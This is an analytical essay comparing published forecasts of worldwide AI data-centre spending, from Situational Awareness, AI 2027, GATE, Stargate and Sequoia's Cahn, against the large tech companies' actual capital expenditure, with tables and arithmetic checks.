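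Chip factories would become a constraint later. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was using less than a tenth of its most advanced capacity for AI in 2024. By 2028 AI would need the equivalent of all of it, and by 2030 four times as much. TSMC had roughly doubled in size in five years and would have to expand at least twice as fast. Aschenbrenner estimated that a large new factory would cost about $20 billion and that the world would need dozens. Together with factories for memory and other parts, these could cost over $1 trillion. He worried that TSMC might not try to expand that fast, since it expected its AI business to grow by only 50 per cent a year.

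The figures for 2024 to 2026 are easier to reach than the later ones because they mostly require TSMC to move capacity from other products to AI, along with more of the specialised memory and packaging that AI chips need. The figures for 2028 and 2030 require new factories and power plants on a scale nobody had yet ordered.

### Railways, telecoms and wars

To show that investing $1 trillion a year was possible, Aschenbrenner compared that sum, which he put at about 3 per cent of American GDP, with earlier building booms. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, or around $100 billion a year today, so they offer little support for spending on this scale. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. In his scenario, AI investment reaches about the same total over the three years from 2024 to 2026, and again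 in 2027 alone.

Aschenbrenner's strongest peacetime example is British railways. Private investment in them from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40 per cent of Britain's GDP at the time, which he converts to $11 trillion over a decade for the United States today. His projected AI investment is far smaller through 2027, at a total of about $1.9 trillion, but it reaches about $16 trillion over the seven years to 2030, half of it in the final year.

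The $8 trillion for 2030 would be about 29 per cent of American GDP on the same conversion. *Situational Awareness* offers only two kinds of comparison for spending of that size. China has put more than 40 per cent of its GDP into investment for two decades, but that includes all its housing, roads and factories. In the Second World War the United States borrowed over 60 per cent of its GDP, and Britain and Japan over 100 per cent, under threats that made cost secondary. Aschenbrenner says that investment above $10 trillion a year would become plausible if AGI made the whole economy grow much faster. His precedents support the 2027 figure well, but the 2030 figure depends on AGI having arrived or being close.

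### AMD's $400 billion forecast

To show that his numbers were not "idiosyncratic", Aschenbrenner cited Sam Altman's reported $7 trillion project and a forecast by AMD, a chip designer that competes with Nvidia. In December 2023 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the market for accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, could exceed $400 billion in four years. That August, the company had forecast $150 billion over the same period, according to Bloomberg News' *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023). The entire chip industry had sales of $597 billion in 2022.

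Since chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, "Situational Awareness" converts AMD's $400 billion accelerator forecast into more than $700 billion of total AI spending. This assumes that accelerators make up about 57 per cent of the total. If they made up half, the total would be $800 billion.

He described the result as "pretty close to my numbers". It is about 30 per cent below his $1 trillion for 2027, but if investment doubles every year, that is a delay of only about six months. He also argued that AMD was surely much less convinced than he was that AGI was near, so its forecast did not depend on his view. That is a fair point, but AMD had its own reason to describe a large market, because Su gave the forecast while launching a chip to compete with Nvidia's. AMD was also plainly unsure of the forecast, having raised it to more than two and a half times the old figure in four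 months.

AMD has since raised its forecast again. Su had forecast a market of $500 billion by 2028, but in July 2026 she said this "looks conservative", according to Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026*. AMD (2026) now puts the accelerator market at about $200 billion in 2025 and $1.4 trillion in 2030. Steady growth between those figures, at about 48 per cent a year, would bring the market to about $435 billion in 2027, slightly above the forecast Aschenbrenner used.

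Converted the same way, AMD's $1.4 trillion for 2030 becomes about $2.5 trillion of total spending, less than a third of Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion. Their forecasts for 2027 are only months apart, but they soon diverge because AMD's market grows by 48 per cent a year while Aschenbrenner's investment doubles.

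## AI 2027: spending derived from chip production

*AI 2027*, published ten months after *Situational Awareness*, also has AI spending reach $1 trillion in 2027. Romeo Dean, who wrote its compute supplement, calculated the spending from estimates of how many AI chips the world could make each year and what each would cost, rather than by extending a trend in investment. His totals cover AI data centres worldwide and appear below beside Aschenbrenner's, in billions of dollars.

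| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 110 | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| *Situational Awareness* | none | 150 | 274 (filled in) | 500 | over 1,000 |

Only the last three of Dean's figures are forecasts, because the supplement came out in April 2025. By then a quarter of 2025 had passed and the large companies had announced their budgets for the year, so 2026 is the first real test of the projected spending path.

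The two forecasts match for 2027 but not for 2024, where Dean's figure is 80 per cent higher and well above the top of Aschenbrenner's $100–200 billion range. Spending therefore grows more slowly in *AI 2027*, by about 55 per cent a year from 2024 to 2027, compared with roughly 88 per cent in *Situational Awareness*.

### How many chips the factories could make

Dean counts chips in H100-equivalents and includes only those at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100, which leaves out ordinary servers. He splits the growth in output into growth in the total area of AI chips produced, at 1.65x a year, and growth in computing power per unit of area, at 1.35x a year. Multiplying these gives about 2.2x a year, which he rounds up to 2.25x.

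The figure for area depends on which stage of manufacturing limits output. Dean expects the production of wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC prints the chips, to become the constraint only after 2027, when growth in chip production would slow to about 1.25x a year. AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production processes in 2023, and some of those lines were reportedly running at only 70 per cent. He calculates that AI chips would use no more than about 40 per cent of the two processes' capacity by 2027, even if AI chip production doubled every year.

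Until then the constraint is advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory through very dense connections. TSMC's packaging capacity had reportedly grown 2.5x in 2024, and the company planned to expand it by 1.6x a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan and double its capacity each year. He then divided that growth by 1.2, because newer packages are harder to make and more of them fail, which gives about 1.65x a year.

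Dean got the same number from high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive kind that AI chips need. Its output had also grown 2.5x in 2024, and SK Hynix, the largest supplier, projected that demand would grow 1.6x a year. He again assumed a doubling and divided by 1.2.

His result of 1.65x is almost the same as the 1.6x that the suppliers were already projecting, because his optimistic and pessimistic adjustments, both round-number judgements, nearly cancel out. The forecast relies on the suppliers' published plans more than the long derivation suggests. Those plans are a reasonable basis for a forecast of two or three years, since packaging and memory lines take a long time to build.

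Dean projected chip efficiency, meaning computing per unit of area, by extending Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35x a year, and he checked the result against Nvidia's product plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, which he thought would be in wide use by 2027, to have six times the performance of an H100 on 2.4 times the area. That is a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over three years, about the same as the trend predicts. Nvidia published more detail about Rubin shortly before the supplement came out, too late for Dean to include.

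He departed from the trend only for 2027, raising the efficiency of the average chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. In the scenario, AI systems are helping to design specialised chips by then. The increase adds about 5 million H100-equivalents to that year's output of 60 million, so the plot of *AI 2027* has a small effect on the production figures.

The starting point is also an estimate. Dean put Nvidia's 2023 shipments at 1.2 million H100-equivalents and its market share at about 60 per cent, which gives a total of 2 million. For 2024 he estimated 5 million, the bottom of the 5–10 million range in *Situational Awareness*.

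### From chips to dollars

The next table shows the rest of the calculation, up to spending. The units-times-cost row and the last row are calculated from Dean's other figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Efficiency (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100-equivalents produced (millions) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
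| Cost of each | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Units times cost (billions) | $100 | $200 | $275 | $500 | $900 |
| Dean's total (billions) | $110 | $270 | $400 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Total exceeds units times cost by | 10% | 35% | 45% | 20% | 11% |

The cost of each H100-equivalent falls because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Dean estimates that an H100 costs about $40,000, including its share of the server and networking, and that its successor, the B200, costs about $50,000. Since a B200 has 2.5 times the performance, it costs $20,000 per H100-equivalent. Over the three years from 2024, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year. This is why spending in *AI 2027* grows by only about half each year while the production of computing power more than doubles.

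The totals are higher than units times unit cost because, according to Dean's footnotes, they also include the building, cooling and power supply. The unit cost, which Dean calls "total cost of ownership", covers only equipment, including servers and networking. Dean does not explain why the extra amount rises from 10 per cent to 45 per cent and then falls to 11 per cent. Adding a constant 25 per cent would have given about $345 billion for 2025, $625 billion for 2026 and $1.1 trillion for 2027.

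Rounding could explain some of the unevenness. Dean appears to have rounded the unit costs to the nearest $5,000, so his $15,000 for 2027 could be anything from $12,500 to $17,500. At those prices the equipment alone would cost between $750 billion and $1.05 trillion, so the 11 per cent for that year means very little. But rounding cannot explain 2025. Even at $27,500 per unit, the equipment would cost about $300 billion, and Dean's total would still be a third higher.

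Electricity use is another check on the totals, because the size of a data centre's cooling and power equipment depends mainly on how much power its chips draw. Dean's figures imply that the chips produced in 2025 need about 8 gigawatts, so the $125 billion left over for buildings, cooling and power comes to about $15 billion per gigawatt. The chips produced in 2027 need 33 gigawatts, but only $100 billion is left over, or $3 billion per gigawatt. Even if the chips cost $12,500 each, less than $8 billion per gigawatt would be left over.

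Nothing in the supplement suggests that data-centre buildings will become so much cheaper in two years. At $15 billion per gigawatt, Dean's chip figures imply total spending of about $760 billion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2027. The published totals for those years therefore look low on his assumptions, or the total for 2025 looks high.

The total for 2024 is also uncertain. Dean's table puts that year's global spending on AI infrastructure at $270 billion, but a footnote on Nvidia's market share uses $230 billion, about 80 per cent of it for chips. The difference does not affect the later totals, because he did not calculate them by growing the 2024 figure, but it changes how fast spending appears to rise in 2025.

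### What follows from starting with chips

Dean derives spending from chip production, whereas Aschenbrenner starts with spending itself. Dean therefore does not have to guess how quickly company budgets will grow, but he must assume that someone will buy every chip at the price he expects. His brief argument for this is that he expects AI developers' revenues to reach tens of billions of dollars a year, which would justify the purchases.

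A forecast based on physical production can still be far off. If the area of chips produced grew by 2x a year after 2024, as Dean thought raw packaging capacity would, and manufacturing difficulties caused no losses, equipment spending in 2027 would be about $1.6 trillion instead of $900 billion. With growth of 1.5x a year, the rate at which TSMC expected demand for AI chips to rise, it would be about $670 billion. Both alternatives keep the forecast's unit cost and efficiency.

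Errors in quantity and price can also offset each other under this method. In 2026, 25 million H100-equivalents at $20,000 each cost $500 billion, but so do 12.5 million at $40,000. Actual spending that matched the forecast would not alone show that the world had as much computing power as Dean predicted.

### The companies' plans for 2025

In a separate chapter on who would own the chips, Dean used the large companies' spending announcements. He began with the research firm Omdia's estimates of what each company spent on AI servers in 2024. He then took each company's announced capital spending for 2025 and assumed that a larger share would go to AI servers. The last column of the table shows what the companies later spent, including finance leases. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

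| | AI servers' share, 2024 | Announced for 2025 | Assumed share, 2025 | Implied spending on AI servers | Total capex in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 55% | 80 | 70% | 56 | 118 |
| Alphabet | 42% | 75 | 58% | 44 | 91 |
| Amazon | 33% | 100 | 48% | 48 | 135 |
| Meta | 50% | 65 | 54% | 35 | 72 |
| **The four** | 44% | 320 | 57% | 183 | 416 |

The four companies spent 30 per cent more than the announced plans Dean had used, partly because that spending includes leases. Without leases, they spent about $378 billion, 18 per cent above the plans. Microsoft's cash spending in 2025 was about $83 billion, close to the $80 billion in Dean's calculation, though the $80 billion may have referred to its fiscal year to June.

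Dean's forecasts for individual companies were too low from the start because the guidance behind them was too low. His worldwide total of $400 billion is less affected, since he derived it from chip production rather than by adding up company budgets. Both calculations cover the same chips, though, so they should agree.

The figures agree only loosely. Dean puts 2025 purchases by the four companies and Elon Musk's xAI, which had announced about $30 billion for AI servers, at 9.7 million H100-equivalents. World production is 11 million, which leaves 1.3 million for all other buyers, including Oracle, CoreWeave and China. By his figures, those buyers acquired about 1.75 million in 2024, so their purchases would have to fall in a year when production more than doubled.

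The fit is worse with the companies' actual spending. Applied to that spending, Dean's assumed shares put the four companies' spending on AI servers at about $213 billion without leases, or $240 billion with them. That would leave only about $62 billion or $35 billion of his $275 billion for equipment to the rest of the world. Either the world spent more on AI equipment in 2025 than he forecast, or the companies spent a smaller share of their budgets on AI servers than he assumed.

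Dean had no company guidance for 2027, so he estimated each owner's share of the world's AI computing power. He gave Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon 18 per cent each, and Meta and xAI 9 per cent each. A leading AI company that now rents its machines would own another 6 per cent, after spending about $90 billion on its own data centres. That figure is consistent with the rest of the supplement, since 6 million H100-equivalents at $15,000 each cost $90 billion.

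Among the owners, the forecast has so far been most clearly wrong about Oracle. Dean included it in a group of smaller American companies and predicted that larger rivals would crowd them out, reducing their combined share from 18 to 9 per cent. Instead, Oracle's capital spending grew faster in 2025 than that of any of the four.

### Spending figures in the story

The main text of *AI 2027* also contains spending figures, which are not all comparable with the totals in the supplement. In a footnote to the chapter on early 2026, annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion over 2025, led by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The $400 billion matches Dean's table but the doubling does not, because spending in the table rises only 48 per cent, from $270 billion to $400 billion.

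Doubling would require $200 billion in 2024. That is Dean's figure for equipment alone in that year, so the footnote may compare a total that includes buildings with one that does not. It may also be left over from an earlier draft. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Eli Lifland said that the team did much of the compute forecast early and basically just ported it into the scenario, and that the compute numbers were relatively easy to adjust afterwards. This process could easily have introduced small inconsistencies. The $400 billion figure, on which the story and the supplement agree, is a better basis for checking the 2025 forecast than the growth rate.

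*AI 2027* includes a panel of statistics that puts "global AI capex" at $1 trillion in late 2026. Smaller type below the number defines it as the cost of ownership of active compute, meaning the cost of all the AI machines then in use, whenever their owners bought them. Dean's equipment costs for 2023 to 2026 add up to $1.075 trillion, so the panel's figure is compatible with the supplement's forecast of $600 billion in spending during 2026. Mistaking the panel's figure for that forecast would overstate it by two-thirds.

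The same panel lists capital expenditure of $200 billion for OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the AI race. This too is the cost of the machines OpenBrain uses, most of which belong to other companies, and its compute bill for the year is only $40 billion. According to an earlier footnote, OpenBrain's data centres had cost $100 billion by late 2025 and held 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is $40,000 per H100-equivalent, which falls between the supplement's all-in costs of $54,000 for 2024 and $36,000 for 2025, as expected for machines bought over both years.

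However, the panel does not match the supplement exactly. It lists the power needed by the world's AI data centres in 2026 as 38 gigawatts, while Dean's table lists 29.

### How confident the writers were

Dean treats only his chapters on chip production and ownership as largely independent of the plot, but he labels four of the five chapters "uncertain but informed", including the one that projects the leading laboratory's costs and revenue. He calls the remaining chapter, on how a leading laboratory divides its computing power between training, experiments and customers, "a best guess not an informed forecast".

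The yearly spending totals have the stronger label for every year to 2027, but the main scenario describes its forecasts through 2026 as much better grounded than its later ones, because they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged that growth in computing power had been mostly on pace in the first year.

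The $1 trillion for 2027 is thus an informed forecast, though one made with much less confidence than those for earlier years. Little of it comes directly from the scenario's plot. The extra chip efficiency that Dean attributes to AI-assisted design adds only about $75 billion of equipment. The plot has a larger indirect effect, through demand for chips. Dean expects the world to produce 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, compared with 43 million in the previous four years combined. Buyers would probably need to see AI earning a great deal of money, or be confident that it soon would, before they paid for that many.

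## Forecasts in the trillions and scenarios with no stated total

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both have AI spending reach about $1 trillion in 2027. Two larger figures from the same period are not forecasts of yearly spending. In February 2024 Sam Altman was reportedly trying to raise up to $7 trillion, and in 2025 economists and AI researchers used their GATE model to calculate that the optimal global investment in AI that year would be $25 trillion.

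### Altman's reported $7 trillion

The $7 trillion figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article, and OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips* (2024) reproduces its opening. People familiar with the project told the newspaper that it would cost several trillion dollars. The $7 trillion is the top of a range that only one of them, who was unnamed, gave for the amount the project "could require raising"; the bottom was $5 trillion. The day before the article appeared, Altman wrote a public post that gave no sum but said the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres than people were planning to build, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet*.

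The money also had a different purpose from the five companies' capital spending. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* describes a network of factories that established chip manufacturers would run, making chips for OpenAI and others. Manufacturers such as TSMC record the cost of such factories in their accounts. Cloud companies pay for it indirectly, through the price of each chip, so adding factory spending to chip spending would count some of the money twice.

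Fortune (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023, and quoted the investor Sam Lessin, who called the plan "showmanship". Aschenbrenner was more sympathetic. He noted in *Situational Awareness* that people had widely mocked the number, but thought it less crazy "if you run the numbers". His own forecast of worldwide investment, with the missing years filled in, totals $3.9 trillion for 2024 to 2028 and $7.9 trillion by the end of 2029, so the world would invest Altman's sum in about six years. Altman's $7 trillion was an extraordinary amount for one project, but as a worldwide total it is below Aschenbrenner's forecast unless the money was to be spent very quickly. The five companies' capital spending for 2024 to 2026 comes to about $1.5 trillion.

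### GATE and the $25 trillion optimum

Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025. It simulates a loop in which investment buys computing power and research, AI takes over more work, the economy grows, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. In the default run, 20 per cent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, immediately goes to AI, according to the launch announcement (Epoch AI, *GATE*, 2025). Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. The five companies' capital spending that year was $452 billion, about one fifty-fifth as much.

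The model has no companies. An imaginary "social planner" makes the investment decisions, dividing the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The planner chooses the division that gives a typical household the most consumption over time, counting future consumption as worth less than present consumption.

A large sacrifice today can be worthwhile on those terms because the potential gain is so large. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year. If full automation added even half of that to annual output, getting it one year sooner would be worth up to $25 trillion.

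In Epoch AI's documentation, the planner pays more for chips the faster it adds them. In the simplest version of the formula, where costs rise with the square of the pace, the planner pays 1 + x/2 times the normal price. Here x is the computing capacity added in a year as a multiple of existing capacity, times an adjustment period in years. With a one-year period, doubling the world's capacity in a year raises the price to 1.5 times normal, and adding ten times the existing capacity raises it to six times normal. In the default run, even steep costs of this kind do not outweigh the benefit of automating work sooner.

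This kind of optimum would predict real spending only if investors were in the planner's position, and they differ from the planner in at least three ways. The planner counts everyone's gains, not just one company's profits. By default, it also knows how much computing power it takes to automate each kind of work, which no investor knows. And it can redirect a fifth of world output without having to persuade lenders. Epoch AI explains in the technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), that it used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. That simplification is sensible for studying growth, but it removes most of what determines a company's budget.

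Epoch AI called the 20 per cent result unrealistic in the launch announcement and advised readers not to treat the model's output as precise predictions. But the announcement also uses the phrase "GATE predicts" for AI investment above 10 per cent of world output, so a reader could easily take the result for a forecast.

Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap by making the model more realistic. They first assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. This barely changed optimal investment in 2025, probably because it lowers the return on research but not on buying chips. They then added a 50 per cent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks. Together, the two changes cut optimal investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, which is still around $15 trillion.

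They listed other possible causes, including future regulation, special taxes on AI profits, the cost of automating physical work and investors' dislike of unfamiliar risks. They also said that the model might be wrong in ways investors could see, and that they could not identify the main cause. They still took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little.

That evidence is weak, because the same default run has the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. The hosts of a podcast episode on the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, found that figure just as hard to believe. However, actual growth in 2027 will not show whether the model is right, because the run assumes trillions of dollars of earlier investment that nobody made.

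### Stargate's $500 billion

Stargate, unlike GATE, was a spending plan announced by actual companies. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centres for OpenAI in the United States. The first investors were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX.

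Spread evenly over four years, the pledge is $125 billion a year, a little over a quarter of the five companies' $452 billion for 2025. The full pledge is larger than their combined 2025 total only because it covers four years. OpenAI also said that the partners would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately", but gave no date for finishing. If they had spent all of that in the first year, the other three years would average $133 billion.

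By September 2025 the partners had plans for nearly 7 gigawatts of data centres and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). That is again about $133 billion a year, but it is planned investment rather than recorded spending. In July 2026 ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), citing the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, reported that the project faced serious risks and that its organisers had yet to prove they could build infrastructure on that scale.

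A separate OpenAI deal in Ohio shows how quickly such totals can change. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments*, reported that in early August 2026 Nvidia was considering $250 billion of financial backing for a 10-gigawatt campus that could cost more than $500 billion. Two weeks later Nvidia settled on backing a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts and put $1.5 billion into SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing the site. By then, reports published on the same day disagreed about the size of the campus. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, gave 8 gigawatts, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, gave 10.

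The five companies' accounts also already include some of Stargate's spending. Oracle owns the chips at the New Mexico site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, so what it spends on them for OpenAI is part of its capital expenditure. Adding $125 billion a year for Stargate to the five-company total would count that spending twice.

### Inferring spending from a number of chips

Some scenarios describe machines without giving their price. A reader can estimate the spending by multiplying the number of chips by the cost of each, then doubling the result, because Aschenbrenner estimates that chips are about half the cost of a cluster. The other half covers buildings, power and networking.

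Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to have about 1 million H100-equivalents. At his price of $25,000 per H100, the chips would cost $25 billion and the whole cluster $50 billion. That fits his table, which gives only "10s of billions", but other reasonable assumptions lead to quite different costs.

| Assumption | Cost per H100-equivalent, installed | Cost of the cluster |
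|---|---|---|
| $25,000 chip, 40% of the total cost | $62,500 | $63 billion |
| $25,000 chip, half of the total cost | $50,000 | $50 billion |
| As above, but computing per dollar improves 35% a year from 2024 | $27,000 | $27 billion |
| *AI 2027*'s total for 2026, divided by chips produced | $24,000 | $24 billion |

The range is therefore about $24–63 billion. Most of the spread comes from the price of computing power, which is easy to overlook because "H100-equivalent" sounds like a product with a fixed price. Aschenbrenner assumed an improvement of about 35 per cent a year for his 2030 cluster, though he warned that shortages could push prices up.

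*AI 2027* allows a test of the method because Dean gives both the number of chips and the total spending. His table puts the world's stock at 4 million H100-equivalents in 2023, 8.5 million in 2024, 18 million in 2025, 40 million in 2026 and 100 million in 2027. Each year's spending pays for the increase in the stock, so the first step is to subtract each year's figure from the next. Spending is in billions of dollars.

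| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4.5 | 9.5 | 22 | 60 |
| Estimate at a constant $50,000 each | 225 | 475 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Estimate with 35% more computing per dollar each year | 225 | 352 | 604 | 1,219 |
| Dean's own total | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

With a constant price, the estimate is nearly double Dean's total by 2026 and three times his total by 2027. With a falling price, it stays within about 22 per cent of his figure every year, partly because Dean assumed a similar fall in prices. The increase in stock understates purchases by 10 to 14 per cent until 2026, probably because some old chips go out of use.

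The New Mexico site is a real example of the same problem. Epoch AI projects that it will hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. At $50,000 each, they would cost $255 billion, about half the Stargate pledge. With the falling price, they would cost about $77 billion.

Estimating worldwide spending from one company's cluster adds much more uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory with OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power, roughly 10 to 15 per cent, added the million-chip cluster and nothing else in a year. Worldwide spending could then be anywhere from $160 billion to $630 billion. The 2026 forecasts in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* would both fall inside that range, as would a forecast of no growth since 2024. The timing is uncertain too, because the owner of a cluster that opens in early 2026 will have bought much of it in 2025.

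### Inferring spending from power

If a scenario gives only a data centre's power, the reader needs a cost per gigawatt to estimate the spending. Recent projects and the two main forecasts imply the following costs.

| | Investment | Power | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate plans, September 2025 | over $400 billion | nearly 7 GW | over $57 billion |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus, August 2026 | over $500 billion | 10 GW | over $50 billion |
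| *AI 2027*, chips produced in 2025 | $400 billion | 8 GW | $50 billion |
| *AI 2027*, chips produced in 2027 | $1 trillion | 33 GW | $30 billion |
| *Situational Awareness*, largest cluster in 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over $10 billion |

The first two rows use announced budgets, so the final bills could differ, but $50–60 billion per gigawatt is a reasonable figure for 2025 and 2026. Aschenbrenner's figure for 2030 is far lower because he assumed that the cost of computing power would fall while electricity use stayed at 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, so more computing power fits into each gigawatt. A 100-gigawatt cluster at the Ohio price would cost $5 trillion, five times the $1 trillion in his table. For a scenario set in 2030, the choice of price per gigawatt could therefore affect the spending estimate more than the scenario's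 own power figures do.

### Scenarios without usable figures

Several narrative scenarios cannot be compared with the companies' accounts even roughly, so the comparison covers only writers who were willing to give numbers. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), for example, is long and detailed. Laine estimates that the world will ship about 40 million humanoid robots in 2033 and that having AI write a simple app will cost a few dollars in 2027, but he gives no capital budget for data centres, number of AI chips or figure for their power.

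Laine comes closest to stating a total in his account of OpenAI's finances. The company has raised "tens of billions" of dollars by 2026, is worth about $10 trillion in 2028 and has a goal of $1 trillion in annualised revenue for 2029. The story gives no basis for estimating how much of that revenue would go to data centres; a quarter would be $250 billion and half would be $500 billion. Laine also includes a market correction that lasts a few months near the end of 2026, but he doesn't say how it affects data-centre construction.

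CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a scenario in which AI fails to transform the economy as quickly as its promoters predicted. Investors lose enthusiasm, and private funding for huge new training facilities "dries up". CFG does not say how far funding falls, so readers can check only the direction. So far, the five companies' spending has risen.

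## Analysts and sceptics who expected slower growth

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts expected the large cloud companies to raise their capital spending by about 20 per cent that year. Growth exceeded 50 per cent both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025).

Over the same period, a few well-known sceptics argued that the spending would not pay for itself. Unlike the analysts who forecast slower growth, the best-known sceptics mostly expected the spending to continue. The companies' accounts show that the analysts underestimated the spending, but they provide much less evidence about whether the sceptics were wrong about the returns.

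### Why 20 per cent was a reasonable guess

In Vanguard's series, the companies' capital spending was $97 billion in 2020, $131 billion in 2021, $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023. Spending grew by an average of about 17 per cent a year, with the fastest growth, 35 per cent, in 2021. Because spending fell slightly in 2023, anyone who forecast 20 per cent growth for 2024 was expecting a recovery.

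Much faster growth also looked hard to sustain. Spending that grows by 50 per cent a year is 7.6 times as large after five years. An analyst who assumed that rate in early 2024, with the economy growing by 5 per cent a year, would have projected that the five companies' capex would pass the telecoms boom's peak share of American GDP in 2026. That would have been a forecast of one of the largest investment booms in the country's history, made a year after ChatGPT came out.

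Booms of this kind also tend to overshoot. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) divides them into four phases. Companies first build because they expect high returns on new capital, then keep building even as interest rates rise. In the third phase they overshoot, when the next investment earns less than it costs to finance, and in the fourth they cut back while they absorb what they have built. The phases have no set length, so several years of rapid growth are compatible with this pattern.

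S&P Global finds that investment relative to depreciation is already higher than at the dot-com peak, but that the financing is not yet as fragile. In 2021, companies in the S&P 500 held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capex, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. They have been running down that cash since, and S&P Global thinks the main risk is that they will switch to debt before their investments produce returns.

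### Cahn's calculation from chip sales to revenue

In September 2023, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated how much customers would have to pay for AI products to justify one year's spending on Nvidia's AI chips. He started with Nvidia's annual sales of those chips, then about $50 billion, according to Fernholz's *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?* He doubled that figure to cover the rest of the data centre, then doubled it again so that the businesses using the chips could earn a gross margin of 50 per cent, which brought the total to $200 billion.

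He repeated the exercise in June 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, and the answer had tripled. He subtracted revenue estimates that he considered generous: $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, $5 billion each for six others such as Oracle and Tesla, and smaller sums for a few more companies. That still left a gap of $500 billion. OpenAI had by far the most AI revenue, at $3.4 billion.

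The $600 billion estimate of required revenue depends heavily on its assumed gross margin of 50 per cent. With the same $300 billion of data-centre costs, a 25 per cent margin would lower it to $400 billion.

The $600 billion is revenue over the whole life of the equipment. If the chips earn money for five years, it comes to $120 billion a year. The yearly requirement reaches $600 billion only if companies buy the same amount every year until five years' worth of chips are running at once. Cahn compared the full sum with one year's sales, which made the gap in 2024 look larger than it was at the time, although a company that planned to keep buying would face the larger gap before long.

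Some critics had compared the chips to railways, which eventually attracted passengers. Cahn mostly agreed, but he pointed out that many railway investors lost their money. The owner of a line between two cities also has more power over prices than the owner of a data centre, because computing by the hour is close to a commodity and new suppliers kept entering the market. Unlike railway track, chips are also superseded by much better versions every couple of years. Cahn expected AI to create a great deal of economic value. He thought the harm would fall mainly on investors, while start-ups, which Sequoia backs, would gain from cheap computing.

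None of this depended on spending being low. The next table shows the data-centre spending implied by Cahn's published totals, including those for 2025 and 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Revenue required | Data-centre spending assumed | The five companies' capex that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 200 | 100 | 162 |
| June 2024 | 600 | 300 | 262 |
| June 2025 | 840 | 420 | 452 |
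| July 2026 | 1,500 | 750 | 805–825 (guidance) |

The last two columns overlap only partly. Cahn based his figures on Nvidia's projected sales rate a few months ahead, so they are not long-range forecasts. But anyone who used his 2024 arithmetic was assuming more spending than the five companies' actual total that year.

He did make one prediction about spending that failed. He expected Nvidia's next chip, the B100, to bring a "final surge" in demand, followed by a reset once companies had stockpiled enough hardware. He gave no date for the reset, but the five companies' spending growth has only sped up since.

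### The Goldman Sachs debate of June 2024

In the same month, Nathan and Grimberg (2024) asked in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs research report, whether about $1 trillion of planned spending would ever pay off. They interviewed two sceptics and published opposing views from three of the bank's analysts and economists.

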